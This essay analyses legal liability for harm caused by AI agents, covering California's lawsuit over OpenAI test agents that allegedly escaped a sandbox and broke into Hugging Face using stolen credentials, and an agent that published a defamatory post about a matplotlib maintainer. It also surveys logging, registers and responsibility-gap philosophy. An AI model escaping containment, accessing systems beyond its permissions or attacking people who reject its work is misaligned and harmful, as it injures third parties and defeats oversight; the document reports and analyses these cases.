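The two sides agree that OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

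The rest of the state's account is allegation. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. He says that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He adds that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

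Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into code databases, foreign government databases with health information, and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they gained administrator-level access. He says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his investigators details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't easily tell how serious most of the 80 were.

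The state's first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. This ground avoids several problems the injured guest would face. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a particular person lost money. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards and whether that was likely to deceive them, so the state can prove it without explaining why the agents acted as they did.

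The other ground is public nuisance, which requires the state to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, affecting a community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is only one company, so Bonta relies heavily on possible future harm. He argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

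Nuisance law can address a danger before it causes the worst harm. Courts long ago treated a gunpowder store in a town as a nuisance even though it had not exploded. The comparison helps California, especially if the state can prove a pattern of escapes. But judges disagree about how far nuisance law should extend beyond its origins in land and public highways. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability in 2017 for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers, whereas Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI could also argue that developers need to test models without safeguards to find out how dangerous they are. That would be a good reason to run the tests, but a weak reason to run them in a sandbox that failed to contain the models.

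Bonta wants court orders that, Engadget reports, would require OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would cost only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state also wants damages, but the heading of the complaint doesn't list them. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

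OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on the allegations.

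Pusateri's point about other labs could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also help the state, because OpenAI would find it difficult to call a problem unforeseeable if every major lab has identified it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier description of the attack as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If OpenAI said this in court to deny causing the harm, it would come close to the defence that AB 316 bars. However, OpenAI might dispute whether AB 316 applies, because the statute covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state rather than Hugging Face.

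### One firm in every role

The case is simpler than most because OpenAI filled every role. In the travel agency example, lawyers could spend a year working out who was responsible for what. Here, OpenAI trained the models, ran the test environment and set the agents their tasks, so it was the developer, host, deployer and user. No customer had changed the settings, and OpenAI can't say that a deployer ignored its manual. It had the right and the practical ability to stop the test. It didn't know what was happening, but monitoring the test was its job.

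The lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada are much harder. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the claimants say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

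In these cases a person deliberately did the killing, and the main claim against OpenAI is that it failed to warn anyone. American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. California makes an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten identifiable people, but OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also says that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. To avoid liability for defective products, the company describes ChatGPT as a "dynamic" online service. Such liability is often strict, and new EU rules extend it to software. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits.

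### Can it be a crime if nobody meant it?

Most serious crimes require a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, and the prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the travel agency's clerk wanted a cheap room, the developer wanted a useful product, and neither wanted anyone to break into a hotel's computers. The AI agent broke in, but the law doesn't recognise it as a person who can commit a crime. There seems to be nobody to convict, although a human clerk who knowingly used the stolen password could go to prison.

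The argument is strong for computer crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in that case, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for having accessed Hugging Face's servers, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the access. AB 316 would not help the prosecutor, because it applies to civil claims. Hugging Face would also have to prove intent if it sued under the federal Act, because its suit would depend on a violation of the same provisions.

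Prosecuting the company instead of its staff doesn't easily solve this. Under US federal law, a company is normally guilty of a crime because an employee committed it in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have combined what several employees knew, but combining their intentions can't show that the company intended a break-in if none of them did.

The argument is weaker for the many crimes that don't require intent. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough for some kinds of manslaughter and for endangering others. If the hotel guest had died, a prosecutor could ask whether someone at the developer knew that the model broke into computers and released it anyway. The crime would be that person's decision to release the model, so the prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the software had a guilty mind.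 In the OpenAI case, the state's civil claims don't require it to choose between the two verbs in Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed". In a criminal case, the difference would matter a great deal, because an engineer who ignored warnings that agents were escaping may have been reckless, while one who missed them was at most negligent.

Legislatures can also create offences that require no guilty mind. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He hadn't wanted the food contaminated, but he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not made sure it was fixed. A similar offence could cover executives who let AI agents with hacking skills run in an insecure test environment. It would be easier to prove than recklessness, but it could also punish people who had relied on their engineers in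 good faith, which is a strong reason to keep the penalties low.

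## What if nobody can tell who set the system running?

California could name OpenAI as a defendant because OpenAI agreed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the hotel guest who broke her wrist might have nobody to name. At first, the hotel may know only that someone logged in from a rented server with a stolen password. American courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then order internet companies to hand over account details, but this works only if a company has kept those details. If they lead to the travel agency, the guest still has to prove what the agency did.

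### Reconstructing the 40-room booking

A useful log has to show who gave the task, what permissions the system had, which model version and instructions were in force, who approved the act, and who could have stopped it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording a similar chain, from a person's stated objective down to the result of each operation on the computer. For the hotel booking, the log might look like this:

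| Time | Entry | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The manager lets the AI agent book hotels, with no limit on spending and no approval step | Agency |
| Monday, 23:10 | The developer replaces version 7 of the model with version 8 and leaves the agency's instructions unchanged | Developer |
| Tuesday, 09:02 | The clerk, using a personal login, asks for 4 rooms for one night | Agency and developer |
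| Tuesday, 09:03 | The AI agent orders 40 non-refundable rooms for $12,000, and nobody approves the order | Developer and hotel |
| Tuesday, 09:03 | The clerk could cancel and the developer's duty engineer could suspend the model, but neither gets an alert | Agency and developer |
| Tuesday, 09:04 | The hotel's system confirms the order | Hotel |

This log shows that the clerk asked for the right number of rooms and so was not at fault, that the manager set no limit, and that the developer changed the model ten hours earlier. If the developer has kept version 7, the agency can ask to have the same request run several hundred times on each version, because a model's output can vary between runs. If version 7 always orders 4 rooms and version 8 orders 40 about once in fifty attempts, the agency has good evidence for a claim against the developer, though it may still owe the hotel $12,000.

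If the log left out the update, the agency would have no reason to ask for that test and would probably blame the clerk or the manager. If it left out the clerk's request, the developer could suggest that the clerk typed 40. If it left out approvals, nobody could rule out that the clerk clicked "confirm" below a summary that read "40 rooms, non-refundable".

If the login record is missing, the request might have come from the clerk, from a colleague with a shared password, or from text that an outsider hid in an email. If it came from an outsider nobody could identify, and the agency still had to pay the hotel, the agency would have no one to recover the money from.

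### Who should suffer when the log is incomplete?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to use the log as the main evidence in tort cases about AI agents. For each harmful step, a court would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals and actions connects that goal to the step, and whether the system had permission to take that step. It would also ask whether the system did something risky, such as making an irreversible commitment, without confirmation.

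One of Yao's cases resembles the hotel booking. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because the sponsorship was a means to his goal, Yao compares him to a customer who hires an independent contractor. Such a customer is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would tend to fall on whoever let the system make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If nothing in the log connected the harmful step to the user's goal, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

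The comparison is strained because an injured person can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent. Yao therefore has to put the developer or deployer in the contractor's place. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

Yao's logging duty is more persuasive. Whichever firm controls the recording would have to keep tamper-evident records (ones in which any later change is detectable) of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions. If records were missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing material would have hurt the firm's case, or require the firm to disprove the claim. Without such a rule, a firm could benefit from keeping poor records, because the developer or deployer most likely to be liable often controls the evidence. (A later section covers the harder question of whether logs can prove that a developer stayed out of a system.)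 However, the rule doesn't help when nobody can find the defendant.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers to run AI agents with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code.

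In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched for personal information about him, and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

Nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh wrote that the deployer was responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent was on. Public records from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, showed him that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack 8 hours into that period. This suggests that software was doing the work, but it doesn't reveal who gave the instructions. He asked the owner to send him a unique key and post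 the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would have proved control of the account without revealing a name.

The operator eventually contacted him anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. By the operator's account, the AI agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it short messages, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. After the post drew a bad reaction, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator also said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent ran for another six days after the attack.

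The operator also shared the file that defined the AI agent's personality. It included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when those two lines had been added or changed. A dated history of the file might have shown whether a person or the software wrote them.

Shambaugh could not verify this account and had no activity logs beyond GitHub's. He put the odds at 75% that the AI agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. More evidence may since have disappeared. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the virtual machine and server that the agent ran on.

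Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little to the public, because personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. The explanation would matter a great deal in a defamation case, though. An operator who ordered the attack would have little defence, while one who knew nothing about it could still face a claim for carelessly giving the software a blog, a combative personality and permission to reply without asking. In California, AB 316 would prevent the operator from arguing that the AI agent caused the harm autonomously.

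A court might also have more success than Shambaugh in finding the operator. The model providers and the server company probably had payment details, which a judge could order them to disclose. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer would leave fewer traces.

### Identifiers and registers

Ordinary accounts are a poor way to identify AI agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that the access keys software uses for services such as hotel booking usually identify a user or device, not a particular running copy of an AI system. An attacker can also imitate a system's name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" AI agent is often several copies running on different models. AI Frontiers, reporting a workshop's proposals, therefore calls for identifiers that record how each agent descends from others, whether it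 lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

An identifier is of little use to a claimant unless it leads to a person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a register linking each system to at least one identified legal person. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes registration, with limited liability as an incentive for owners to take part, though courts could still reach the owners' own assets as a backstop. This arrangement might favour owners over the injured hotel guest, who could identify a defendant but still recover too little to pay for her treatment.

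Another proposal addresses that problem by requiring proof that somebody can pay. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), all five liability doctrines it tests, including negligence and strict liability, fail when no developer or deployer can be identified. The proposal borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, and calls for registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and a power of suspension.

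Burgess suggests instead that responsibility could extend to AI agents themselves when it is impractical to trace a decision to a human, although he leaves ultimate responsibility with the owner. A good reply, given in the abstract, is that legal personhood alone would give a claimant a defendant to name, but no representative, no assets and no way to make the system stop.

### When one AI agent gives work to another

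Suppose the travel agency's AI agent asks another firm's agent to find a cheap hotel, and that agent creates a third to reserve the rooms. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that even if each agent logs its own actions perfectly, people often can't tell from the logs which actions belonged to the same task or how authority passed between systems. The hotel would have a record of the order and the agency would have a record of the clerk's request, but nobody could reliably connect them.

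*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which identifies the person responsible for an AI agent, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission to act. In its example, Alice owns an AI agent and gives it a signed permission to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After the permission expires, Alice still owns the agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further restrictions, such as limiting how many times AI agents can pass authority on or requiring several people to approve.

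Signed permissions can also prevent mistakes. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. If the clerk had signed for 4 rooms at $1,200, an order for 40 would not have matched. The paper's own protocol checks each purchase against a total limit as well as a limit per transaction. Without the total limit, three AI agents that each had permission to spend $1,200 could together spend $3,600 on what the agency intended as one booking.

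These methods are less reliable over long chains. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no protocol can cryptographically prove which person authorised an action after three or four handovers. Proposed fixes would make each handover narrow the permissions and let every party check the signatures, but they were not yet in production. Srinivasan (2026) wants policymakers to require traceability before serious harm forces courts to improvise. That seems sensible for purchases, where the payment already leaves a record, but a detailed mandate now could lock in methods that don't yet work well.

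### Limits that are only advice

A log may show that an AI agent had a limit without showing whether anything enforced it. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, most of them AI assistants or companions (systems that people treat as friends or partners). They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Whether a limit held depended on whether program code enforced it or it was only written in the model's instructions.

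For instance, an assistant called Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant, GAIA, instructs its model not to repeat offers the user has declined, which works only if the model complies. A third project sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model produces a specific marker for staying silent. Users can't tell from the conversation which of these arrangements is in place.

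Some of the women set limits only after something went wrong. One restricted her companion to reading files after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another, whose companion had revealed her occupation in a forum post, relied on an informal understanding that it would consult her. The interviews were few, nearly all the women were in romantic relationships with their companions, and the researchers read the projects' code without running it. So we can't tell from the study how often such limits fail, but it does show that limits that look alike to users can work very differently.

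The log of the hotel booking should therefore record how each limit worked. If the manager had written "never book more than 10 rooms" in the AI agent's instructions, the model could still have booked more. A booking program that rejected larger orders would have stopped the purchase whatever the model did. A manager who knew the difference and still chose the written instruction would be harder to excuse.

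### Privacy, cost and operators who don't comply

A complete log of the travel agency's AI agent would contain customers' names, travel dates and perhaps medical needs. A public register could also expose people with good reasons to publish anonymously. AI Frontiers replies that identifier systems should collect limited data under clear rules about who may use it, and that they can link an AI agent to a human without disclosing that person's identity. For example, a register might keep the name sealed until a court orders its release.

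Feng and colleagues make the useful suggestion that users need not review everything an AI companion writes for itself, but should be able to check its records about them and any actions that affect outsiders, such as public posts and purchases. One of the women chose not to read her companion's letters to its pen pals, who were real people. Her wish to give it privacy is understandable, but it would be a poor answer to a pen pal harmed by a letter.

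Cost is a stronger objection for small firms and hobbyists, who may struggle to store detailed records securely for years. Record-keeping duties could depend on the risk, so that an AI agent with a credit card needs a fuller log than one that only sorts photographs. For the travel agency, a strict spending limit would probably cost less than perfect records and prevent more harm.

Operators who ignore the rules are the hardest to deal with. Shambaugh notes that safeguards at the major AI companies won't help with open-source models on personal computers, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce identification. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that organisations should admit only registered AI agents. A hotel could refuse bookings from unregistered systems, and most travel agencies would then have a commercial reason to register. But someone who wanted to attack a stranger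 could have an AI agent use an ordinary account and pose as a human. MJ Rathbun was easy to recognise as an AI agent partly because it presented itself as one.

Some victims will therefore never find a defendant. In Britain, motor insurers fund a scheme that compensates people injured by drivers nobody can trace. A similar fund for AI agents would make deployers who insure their systems pay for harm caused by those who don't. It would also need a way to decide whether an AI agent was involved, which Shambaugh could not establish with certainty even after the operator came forward.

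## Can there be harm for which no person is to blame?

Suppose investigators recover every log of the break-in at the second hotel, identify everyone involved, and conclude that nobody did anything wrong, even though the guest's wrist was broken. Philosophers call such a case a "responsibility gap", and some expect AI systems to make these cases common.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes several kinds of responsibility gap that a report for the European Commission distinguished. In a culpability gap there is nobody to blame, in an accountability gap there is nobody to explain publicly what happened, and in a compensation gap there is nobody to pay for the harm. The law can close a compensation gap by requiring someone to pay even if they were not at fault, but this does not make that person blameworthy. The hardest philosophical disputes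 are therefore about blame.

### Matthias's argument

The term dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. Some machines keep learning while people use them, so neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict or control what they do.
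3. These machines learn partly by trial and error, so some of them will cause harm.
4. There will therefore be harm for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the movements of the people who work there. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. No manual could do that for this lift, because it has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it.

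Matthias says it wouldn't be enough for the manufacturer to predict the lift's behaviour statistically, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. But we often blame people who could foresee only a risk. Someone who drives through a town at twice the speed limit, for example, doesn't know whether they will hit anyone. The first premise is plausible only if knowing about a serious risk can count as knowing the relevant facts, and the makers of learning machines often know about such risks.

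Most of today's language models also differ from the lift, because their weights stay fixed between updates and the developer can test them before release, but they can still be surprising. In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) point out that training starts from random weights, uses random batches of data, and ends at one of possibly billions of workable results. They conclude that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so the developer must be responsible for all of them or none. This seems too strong. If version 8 of the travel agency's model orders 40 rooms instead of 4 in one test out of fifty, the developer can foresee that some customers will get wrong orders, even though it can't tell which ones.

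### Sparrow's robot aircraft

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI makes no targeting error and has a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, Sparrow thinks they eventually stop being responsible for a system that learns and chooses for itself, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. He also thinks it would be unfair to punish the commanding officer for an attack if the aircraft really chose the target itself. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets. Putting the aircraft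 on trial would make sense only if we could punish it, which would require it to be capable of suffering.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them, and their commanders don't fully control what they do. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

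Sparrow's case against blaming the officer requires the aircraft to choose its targets, in a sense he admits is somewhat mysterious, and not just to be unpredictable. An AI agent that misreads a request for 4 rooms probably doesn't choose in that sense, so the comparison with artillery may fit it well enough.

### Blame for an earlier decision

Whoever decided to use the system may be to blame for that decision even if they couldn't control what the system did later. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame her for drinking when she knew she would drive. This reply accepts that blame requires control, but not that the person must have it at the moment of harm. Danaher reports a similar argument by Di Nucci, who thinks that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves.

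The reply works when a manager thoughtlessly gives an AI agent unlimited spending power, but it fails when the decision was reasonable. An agency that bought a well-tested tool and set a sensible limit has done nothing wrong, unlike the driver, who had done something wrong before the crash. Søgaard and Stamatiou credit Königs with the related point that a gap arises only where the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. That rules out many supposed gaps, probably including the 40-room booking.

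### Responsibility shared across a group

Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, finds that it is harder to blame anyone when several people's instructions shape what an AI agent does, a difficulty business ethicists call the problem of "many hands".

Sharing responsibility can't create blame if everyone involved was faultless. But considering people together can reveal a fault that is hard to see when we consider each person alone. Suppose an engineer at the developer knew that the model sometimes multiplied orders, and the agency's manager knew that nothing would stop a large order. Neither could tell alone how likely an expensive mistake was, but they could have if they had shared what they knew. If either had good reason to ask the other and didn't, that person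 is at least partly to blame.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control", the principle that humans rather than computers should keep control of decisions to use lethal force. It gained wide support before anyone had explained in detail what made control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control.

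Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they were different. The paper's example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An AI agent that booked 4 rooms only because most earlier orders were for 4 would also fail the tracking condition, even though the clerk got what she wanted.

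Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold that person to account for those effects. The person doesn't have to be present when the system acts.

These conditions challenge Matthias's claim that learning machines inevitably escape human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control depends on the surroundings and institutions as well as the machine. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it drove only in lanes that cyclists can't enter.

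But the paper itself describes a responsibility gap. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though everyone may have meant well. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may have it under meaningful control, and is clearly to blame for the result.

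### Taking responsibility without fault

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* similarly proposes that people share the task of taking responsibility when medical AI leaves them with uncertainty they can't remove.

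These proposals reject the premise that responsibility always requires control. They are convincing for some duties. A general can promise in advance to explain a robot's actions, apologise to the victims' families and resign if necessary. Her promise closes the accountability gap and gives the families someone to turn to, which matters a great deal to Sparrow. But it leaves the culpability gap open, because it doesn't make her guilty of an attack that she had no way to prevent and no reason to expect.

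### Is the gap real, and is it bad?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept them but aren't very concerned. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that they exist. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if we can trace the harm to a human, we can hold that human responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, he concludes that nobody should be blamed and so there is no gap.

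Other critics point out that humans are unpredictable too. *Find the Gap* argues that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of their actions, and that moral responsibility would make no sense if this always excused them. Søgaard and Stamatiou reach a similar conclusion about foreseeability. They list Königs among the philosophers who think the supposed gaps leave our existing practices intact.

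Tigard's argument allows for harm that is nobody's fault, and Matthias accepts that such harm existed long before learning machines. He describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that such cases will become far more common. How worried we should be therefore depends partly on how often AI systems harm people even when everyone takes reasonable care, and philosophers can't work out that frequency from first principles.

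The injured guest may still feel that a company profiting from its model's successes should also be responsible for the model's failures. Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss a similar argument for holding developers responsible for everything their networks do. The argument seems to be a good reason to make the company pay, though not to blame its engineers.

Danaher goes further than Königs or Tigard and argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, may feel guilty whatever she decides, and others may blame her unfairly. A machine could make the choice without the distress, but the doctor benefits only if everyone resists looking for a human to blame afterwards.

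Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and to machines reliable enough to make them. He accepts that delegating too much could weaken our moral abilities. He also considers the objection that firms would use machines to disguise their own decisions. He replies that firms should justify delegation openly beforehand and that social insurance could compensate anyone harmed.

A harder objection, which Danaher also discusses, is that someone has to tell the machine how to weigh the two patients. That could make the tragic choice more explicit and move it from the doctor to the designer. The designer at least has more time and doesn't have to face the patients. None of this helps the travel agency, because booking 4 rooms isn't a tragic choice.

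### The moral crumple zone

Many organisations will blame somebody even where philosophers worry that nobody is to blame. Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Danaher reports her argument that autonomous driving systems can lead people to blame the human user, who usually had no say in the design, instead of the firms that own and control the technology.

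The travel agency's clerk is an obvious person to blame, even though the log shows that she did nothing wrong. Her login is on the request, and her manager knows her name but has probably never met anyone from the developer. According to Krook, people whom AI agents hire through online labour platforms are also vulnerable. A courier who unknowingly delivers stolen goods for an AI agent may be the only person the police can find.

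Putting a human in charge can make this worse. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a human supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. If the agency made the clerk approve 600 bookings an hour, she would probably miss many of the bad ones, and blaming her would protect whoever designed her job.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a fairer standard in their discussion of pilots and automatic collision-avoidance systems. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. The designers should make that check reasonably easy, and if they don't, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

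### What if the developer could have stopped it?

Matthias noted that the creator of an autonomous system might be unable to intervene because the system acts out of sight and the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. By contrast, a developer that keeps access might be able to stop the model but not know about a fault because it hasn't read its own logs, which would show the fault.

On Matthias's account, responsibility requires knowledge of the relevant facts as well as a stop button. The developer's duty engineer did not know about the 40-room order, so at 09:03 on Tuesday she lacked the control that blame requires. Even if she had been watching, she would have had less than a minute to prevent the order.

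However, her employer may be to blame for her ignorance, just as the driver is to blame for being drunk. If other travel agencies used version 8 in the ten hours before the clerk's request, the logs may already have contained several orders for ten times too many rooms. An automatic alert for such orders would have been easy to set up, and it could have led the engineer to restore version 7 before the clerk started work. If the developer had reason to expect the problem, it can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know.

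The developer would have a much better excuse for not knowing about the fault if the clerk's order were the first to go wrong, or if finding the fault meant reading thousands of customers' private messages. Retained access lets a developer learn more, but it does not oblige the developer to watch everything.

The answer is less definite under the tracing condition. The agency's manager knows that customers and hotels will blame the agency for bad bookings, but believes that the model reliably orders the number of rooms requested. The engineer who tested version 8 knows about the one-in-fifty error, but assumes that every agency sets its own limits and that mistakes are the agencies' problem. This closely resembles the paper's example of the programmers and commanders. If the tracing condition requires one person to understand both the model's weakness and their own responsibility, nobody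 satisfies it, and the booking leaves a responsibility gap.

But a person can also meet the condition by merely being in a position to understand. The manager doesn't qualify unless the developer disclosed the error or the agency could reasonably have found it. The engineer more plausibly qualifies, because her firm can still withdraw the model she tested. She should easily see that people might blame her for leaving it in use. On this reading, retained access helps close the gap by making it less reasonable for her to think that her responsibility ended when the agency switched the system on.

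The developer could still divide the work so badly that no one person meets the condition. One team might know about the error while another decides when to suspend the model, and neither might expect to answer for a bad booking. The developer could fix this by naming one engineer to approve each update, giving her the test results and the power to withdraw it, and telling her she will have to answer for the decision. Without the results or the power, she would be another crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little control over.

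## What can a developer still do after others have begun to use its system?

The developer's engineer could withdraw version 8 only because the travel agency's AI agent depends on a model that the developer hosts. If the agency had downloaded the model, she could have warned the agency about the ordering error but not removed the faulty version.

A developer can have up to seven powers. It can shape the model's behaviour in training, change the instructions or filters around it, replace it with another version, read its logs, suspend one customer's account, withdraw the model from everyone, and withhold future versions. These powers are greatest when customers use the model through the developer's own service, as in the example.

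### Changing how the model behaves

Training happens before delivery, but its effects last as long as anyone uses the model. The developer chooses which examples the model learns from and which behaviour to reward, and the weights change accordingly. If a developer rewarded a model slightly more often for recommending one hotel chain, a travel agency using the model would book that chain a little too often, and the preference would not appear in any setting. The agency might notice if it compared hundreds of recommendations with prices and reviews, but it would first have to suspect a bias. It could avoid the bias only by choosing another model or, if the developer allowed it, by training this one further.

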